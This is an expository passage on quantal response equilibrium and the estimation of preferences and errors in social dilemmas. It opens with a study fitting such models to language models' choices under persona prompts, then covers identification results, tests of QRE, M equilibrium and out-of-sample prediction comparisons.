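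Each model played three dilemmas lasting one to five rounds, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round. In a public goods game, each contributed token returned less than one token to the contributor but increased the two players' combined earnings. In a collective-risk dilemma, both players could lose money if their joint contribution fell short of a threshold. In the third dilemma, players drew on a shared resource that could collapse. Choices also had environmental effects, which the prompt reported separately from money. The prompt also disclosed the fixed rule the partner followed, so the researchers didn't have to estimate the model's beliefs about its partner.

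Utility put weights on material payoffs, equality and the environment, with a further parameter for the partner's share of the material weight. The sizes of the three weights add up to one, which fixes the scale of λ. The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_short(a)] + ε/11

Here ε is the probability of a lapse (a tremble), in which the model picks one of the 11 actions at random. The parameter ω is the probability of considering only the current round, and P_full and P_short are the logit probabilities with and without the later rounds. Both include a habit bonus b in the exponent for the action chosen in the previous round. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rounds in P_full.

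The strength of habit, b, can be expressed in tokens. Abels and colleagues measure utility in units of ten tokens, so with λ = 20, a purely self-interested player has log-odds of 2 of choosing an action that earns one token more than the alternative. If b is also 2, the player is as likely to repeat the last action as to switch to one that earns a token more.

For each game, Abels and colleagues generated 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and numbers of rounds, and repeated 100 of them ten times. Repetition helps separate noise from preferences because the researchers change nothing between runs. They used 24 persona prompts describing what the model should prioritize, plus a control condition with no persona. They estimated the parameters by Bayesian methods, with priors that favored precise, far-sighted choice unless the data indicated otherwise.

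The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a planner that made almost no errors and had the preferences described in the persona prompt. It also did better than a model that kept those preferences but was allowed its own λ, lapses, habits and planning, and better than one that estimated the preferences but assumed almost perfect choice. Estimating both the preferences and the decision-making parameters therefore improves prediction, but Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove they have separated the two correctly. For example, a low contribution could come from indifference to the partner or from ignoring later rounds.

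A model fitted to one dilemma and applied to another without refitting usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the almost error-free planner with the intended preferences. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the shared-resource game, and predictions of Muse's choices in the public goods game from the shared-resource game. Models fitted to the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two.

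The likelihood improved in every transfer, but this is weaker evidence. The planner assigns almost no probability to actions other than its preferred one, so its likelihood is very low whenever the model does something else. Abels and colleagues also transferred λ, habits and lapses along with the preferences, so the results don't show how much of the success came from the preferences.

Questionnaires were less informative about behavior in the dilemmas. Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of one-off choices, such as dividing money or giving some up for an environmental cause. Without a persona, all three models appeared to value the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the dilemmas, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero, and the weight on the environment was also lower than in the questionnaires. Predictions of each dilemma's final round based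 on the questionnaire estimates were too low for how much the models would earn for themselves. Poor planning can't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

Persona prompts shifted the estimates in the intended direction, but by different amounts in different games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the shared-resource game. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona and each game, so other wordings might give different weights.

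When a prompt doesn't disclose the partner's rule, the researcher also has to estimate the model's beliefs about how the partner will respond. According to Abels and colleagues, a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues used language models' choices in one-shot games to infer their assumptions about how opponents reason. These beliefs can determine whether a selfish player would cooperate. In the sequential dilemma with R = 65, GPT-4o's average estimates were that 65% of others would return cooperation and 33% would cooperate after a defection. With those beliefs, a selfish first mover would lose 0.7 points by cooperating. If GPT-4o instead expected others to respond as it did, cooperating 98% of the time after cooperation and 2% of the time after defection, a selfish first mover with the same beliefs would gain 37.6 points by cooperating.

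## What a good fit can and cannot show

A good fit is evidence for a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Logit models can, because they restrict how errors behave. Without such restrictions, Haile and colleagues proved, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can reproduce any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as every action has a positive probability. Their argument has four premises:

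1. Players take the action with the highest expected payoff plus an error.
2. The errors on each action average zero.
3. Players have correct beliefs about how often others choose each action.
4. The researcher may choose any joint distribution for a player's errors.

The third premise implies that the observed frequencies determine every expected payoff. The researcher then only has to choose a distribution in which errors outweigh the payoff differences as often as people chose the worse action. The second premise allows this, because rare large errors in one direction can balance common small ones in the other.

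### Selfish players who cooperate 80% of the time

Suppose 80% of selfish players cooperate in the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). With correct beliefs, they expect cooperating to earn 1.8 points less than defecting. Let the error on cooperating be +2 with probability 0.8 and −8 with probability 0.2, which averages zero. Let the error on defecting be +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Once the errors are added to the expected payoffs, cooperating is better by at least 0.1 points when its error is +2, and defecting is better when that error is −8. So 80% of players cooperate, which matches their beliefs, and this is a QRE.

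These two errors are independent but have different distributions. Even with the same distribution, they could still produce 80% cooperation if they can be correlated. Suppose the error on defecting is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, and the error on cooperating is 2 points higher, or 8 points lower if adding 2 would take it above 5. Both errors are then uniform between −5 and 5, and 80% of players still cooperate.

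| Restriction on the two errors | Is 80% cooperation possible? |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | Yes |
| Same distribution | Yes |
| Independent, with the same distribution | No |
| Exchangeable (swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged) | No |

Exchangeable errors are as likely to favor cooperating by 1.8 points as defecting by 1.8 points, so neither can happen more than half the time. Independent errors with the same distribution are always exchangeable, which is why the selfish logit model can't predict a cooperation rate above one half.

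Haile and colleagues don't regard their result as an objection to QRE, but they recommend working out which outcomes a model could have produced before judging its fit. By that standard, fitting a selfish logit model to the pooled cooperation rate from one symmetric dilemma provides almost no evidence for the model, because for any rate below one half there is a λ that fits.

### Regular and symmetric QRE

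In reply to an early draft of that paper, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, restricted the choice probabilities directly. Regular QRE requires every action to have a positive probability and the probabilities to change smoothly with expected payoffs. It also has two conditions that data can contradict:

- **Monotonicity:** players choose an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff.
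- **Responsiveness:** raising the expected payoff of one action, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.

Monotonicity alone implies that selfish players in a dilemma cooperate less than half the time. Responsiveness adds no restriction in a single game, because it concerns changes in payoffs.

The logit model restricts how cooperation can vary between games, such as the four in which Charness and colleagues varied only the reward R. A selfish player there expects to lose 1 + p(6 − R) dollars by cooperating, where p is the probability that the other player cooperates. If cooperation stayed the same or fell when R rose, this loss would shrink, and players who respond only to payoff differences would cooperate more. That is a contradiction, so cooperation must rise with R. The observed rates do rise, from 23% to 60%, but the highest violates monotonicity, which requires selfish players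 to cooperate less than half the time in these games.

The first two cooperation rates are also hard to explain with the model. At the actual rates, the expected loss was $1.69 when R = 3 and $1.68 when R = 4. Under regular QRE, this one-cent difference would have to account for an increase of 11 percentage points in cooperation, although some of the increase could be chance.

Friedman and Mauersberger add three symmetry conditions: all players follow the same response rule, their choices depend only on payoff differences, and renaming the actions doesn't affect those choices. They prove that, when every player has two actions, a regular QRE meets these conditions if and only if players with a larger gap in expected payoff between their actions also have choice probabilities further from 50–50.

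Suppose again that row players in the example game cooperate 40% of the time and column players 20%. Column players then lose more by cooperating and also defect more often, so this is a symmetric QRE. Every other pair of cooperation rates below one half is also a symmetric QRE in this game, because whoever cooperates less faces the more cooperative opponent and loses more by cooperating. In the laboratory game with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0, players lose less by cooperating when their opponent is more cooperative, so symmetry rules out every pair of unequal rates, whereas regular QRE allows them.

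Friedman and Mauersberger also apply their conditions to the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, using strategies that depend on past play only through a small number of states. In some regular QREs of this game, players cooperate more often after a defection than after cooperation, but symmetry rules these equilibria out.

### Testing QRE without choosing an error distribution

*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) tests QRE by comparing several games with the same actions. It assumes that changing the payoffs doesn't change the distribution of errors, a condition called invariance.

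Suppose a player used their choice probabilities from each game in the next game, and those from the last game in the first. If the player follows QRE, this can't raise their total expected payoff, holding the other players' behavior in each game fixed. Otherwise the player could have done better by making this change, because each set of probabilities is still used once and any total penalty for choosing precisely stays the same.

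With two games, A and B, and two actions, the test reduces to

(ΔU_A − ΔU_B)(P_A − P_B) ≥ 0

where P is the probability of cooperating. Cooperation must be at least as common in the game where a player loses less by cooperating.

We can apply this to the eight games that Gächter and colleagues ran with students in Nottingham, assuming selfish utility and correct beliefs. The reward is 500 in every game, and the table lists the games in order of expected loss at the actual cooperation rates.

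| T | P | S | Expected loss from cooperating | Students cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 105 | 49% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 144 | 45% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 174 | 38% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 178 | 36% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 226 | 38% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 242 | 28% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 274 | 33% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 343 | 28% |

In only two of the 28 pairs of games are the cooperation rates in the opposite order to the one predicted, by 2 and 5 percentage points. Every cooperation rate is also below one half, so selfish players with exchangeable errors could have produced results close to these.

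The selfish model nearly passes the test, but its errors would need a strange distribution to explain the data. For 49% to cooperate at a loss of 105, the difference between the two errors would have to be smaller than 105 units only 2% of the time. For cooperation to fall to 28% at a loss of 242, the difference would have to be between 105 and 242 units 42% of the time. Small errors are more common than this distribution implies, so a concern for the other player seems a better explanation.

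Melo and colleagues ran their own experiment with 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played two or four card-matching games with three actions, taking both the row and the column role. The pooled choices contradicted QRE, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a 5% threshold of 30.0. All the violations came from the row role, the only one in which payoffs differed between games. Allowing for risk aversion didn't change this result.

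Testing each student separately rejected QRE for only 29 of the 96. When people have different response rules, their average choices can fail the test even if each person follows their own rule consistently, at least in games with three or more actions. But the individual tests are weak evidence that the other 67 students followed QRE. Each student played a game only 10 or 20 times, and on average about 42% of the inequalities were violated. The individual tests also check only whether a student responded sensibly to assumed beliefs, not whether the group was in equilibrium.

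Haile and colleagues suggest another test, which removes actions instead of changing payoffs. In a sequential dilemma, an experimenter could let the first mover cooperate, defect or opt out, and then repeat the game without one of these options. If the errors on the remaining actions keep the same distribution, removing an option can't make another one less likely. The cooperation rates without defection and without opting out also can't add up to more than 100% plus the rate with all three options. Suppose first movers cooperate 20% of the time with all three options, 60% when they can't defect and 70% when they can't opt out. Each increase is possible on its own, but together they contradict QRE, because 60% and 70% add up to more than 120%. The test assumes that second movers respond to cooperation in the same way whatever else the first mover could have done, which might not be true of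 reciprocal players.

### Relaxing correct beliefs

All these versions of QRE require correct beliefs. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) find this implausible because players who make mistakes when choosing would need beliefs that solve equations with no exact solution. They cite an unnamed behavioral economist who likes the quantal response part of QRE but not the equilibrium part.

M equilibrium relaxes both assumptions of QRE. Players must choose better actions more often than worse ones, but by any margin. Their beliefs can be wrong and differ between people, as long as they imply the same ranking of actions as correct beliefs would. The theory has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a set of possible choices and beliefs instead of a single point.

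In a selfish prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever a player believes, so M equilibrium allows any belief and any cooperation rate up to one half for each player. This covers a quarter of all possible pairs of rates. The earlier stag hunt, where cooperating is better if the other player cooperates more than two thirds of the time, has two M equilibria. In one, both players cooperate at least two thirds of the time and believe that the other does too. In the other, both cooperate at most half the time and can believe that the other cooperates at any rate up to two thirds. M equilibrium rules out a cooperation rate of 60%, because most players would then be choosing the worse action.

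Unlike QRE, M equilibrium can allow for the widely varying guesses that Charness and colleagues collected. But the version that assumes selfish players doesn't explain why people who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate.

Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium with five versions of a matching pennies game for which Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k models predict the same behavior. Choices and beliefs differed substantially between the versions, and beliefs didn't match choices. The results were consistent with M equilibrium, but a theory that allows more outcomes is harder to contradict. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticizes M equilibrium for allowing unrealistically large sets of choices even in simple games, and for requiring beliefs to rank all the actions correctly, including the bad ones. The second criticism doesn't apply to a dilemma, where ranking two actions is the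 same as identifying the better one.

### Predicting choices in new games

Choosing the model that best fits the data favors flexible models. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, instead tested how well models predict choices in games that were not used to estimate their parameters. They combined ten sets of experimental data, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and converted all payoffs to expected cents so that λ would have the same units throughout. They estimated each model on nine tenths of the games and calculated the likelihood of the choices in the remaining tenth. They did this for each tenth in turn, and repeated the procedure with ten random divisions of the games.

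QRE predicted better than two models with limited steps of reasoning in five of the data sets, but worse in several others and in the combined data. One was a level-k model with trembles, and the other was a cognitive hierarchy model, in which players respond without error to a mixture of all the levels below them. Quantal level-k, which combines steps of reasoning with logit errors, predicted best overall, which suggests that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors both matter.

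Wright and Leyton-Brown then tried simpler and more complex variants. The scores in the table are base-10 logarithms, so a score of 90 means that the model gave the choices in the held-out games a probability 10⁹⁰ times as high as random guessing would.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive hierarchy, no errors above level 0 | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
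| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
| Best-scoring variant, with levels up to 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

They recommend the two-parameter model, whose parameters are a single λ and the average level of reasoning. It assigned the held-out choices about 66 times the probability that quantal level-k did, with three fewer parameters.

QRE's ranking changed between versions of this research. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2012) divided the data by individual choices, so the same game could appear in both the estimation and the test data. QRE then beat level-k and cognitive hierarchy on the combined data. The later version kept each game's choices together, which makes the test harder, and both models beat QRE. It also added a tenth data set and stopped limiting each source to 400 choices, so the new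 division may not be the only reason for the change.

The ranking may not apply to prisoner's dilemmas, which players can solve by ruling out dominated actions once. In the earlier version, only two of the 128 games could be solved this way, and all the models predicted those two about equally well.

Later work has mostly refined the combination of noise and limited reasoning. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) calls quantal cognitive hierarchy the state of the art for games played once, and studies how level-0 players behave rather than assuming they choose at random. If level-0 players chose the action that could produce the largest joint payoff, they would all cooperate in the example game, and the model could predict cooperation rates above one half without altruism. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021)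 reports that a related model, Quantal Hierarchy, had the best overall rank on held-out data from market entry, beauty contest, centipede and bargaining games. The much larger study by Zhu and colleagues found that predictions improved further when noise could vary from game to game.

### From predictions to motives

A model can predict well even if its parameters don't mean what their names suggest. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's quantal level-k model, with payoffs measured in cents, level-1 players had a λ of 0.16, but level-2 players believed it was 0.05. Level-2 players may really underestimate others, or they may expect to meet some level-0 players as well, which the model can represent only as a lower λ for level 1. The ordinary level-k model gave only an imprecise estimate of the share of level-0 players (18%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 42%), because the data weren't enough to separate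 people who always choose at random from people who occasionally tremble.

How much evidence a researcher needs for a fitted model depends on what they claim it does. If the model is only meant to summarize observed frequencies, it should have fewer parameters than there are frequencies and fit the data almost as well as the frequencies themselves, so fitting one λ to one cooperation rate doesn't summarize anything. If the model is meant to predict behavior in new games, the researcher should hold out whole games and score rival models on them too. The held-out games should differ from the rest in the way that matters for the application, so someone who wants to predict cooperation at high stakes should hold out the games with the highest stakes.

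Very different motives can produce the same choices, so a good fit is not enough to show that the estimates measure people's actual preferences and errors. Each explanation in the table predicts 80% cooperation in the example game. The last column shows what each one predicts if we triple all the payoffs and keep its parameters and errors the same.

| Explanation | Example game | Payoffs tripled |
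| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish players with errors of +2 or −8 on cooperating | 80% | 0% |
| Altruism weight of 1, logit errors with λ = 1 | 80% | 96% |
| Warm glow worth 3.2 points, logit errors with λ = 1 | 80% | 32% |

A second game could therefore separate these three explanations, but only if the error distribution is the same in both games. If it can change with the payoffs, selfish players can again produce any result. Choices in a single game would then contain no information about unknown payoffs, as Haile and colleagues point out, so a researcher could not use them to infer how much players value each other's earnings.

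Changing the payoffs can't show whether the errors of +2 and −8 come from mistakes or tastes, because both would produce the same choices. To tell them apart, an experimenter could explain to the cooperators that defecting pays them more whatever the other player does, and then let them choose again. Those who switch to defecting were probably confused, and those who still cooperate probably have a reason to.
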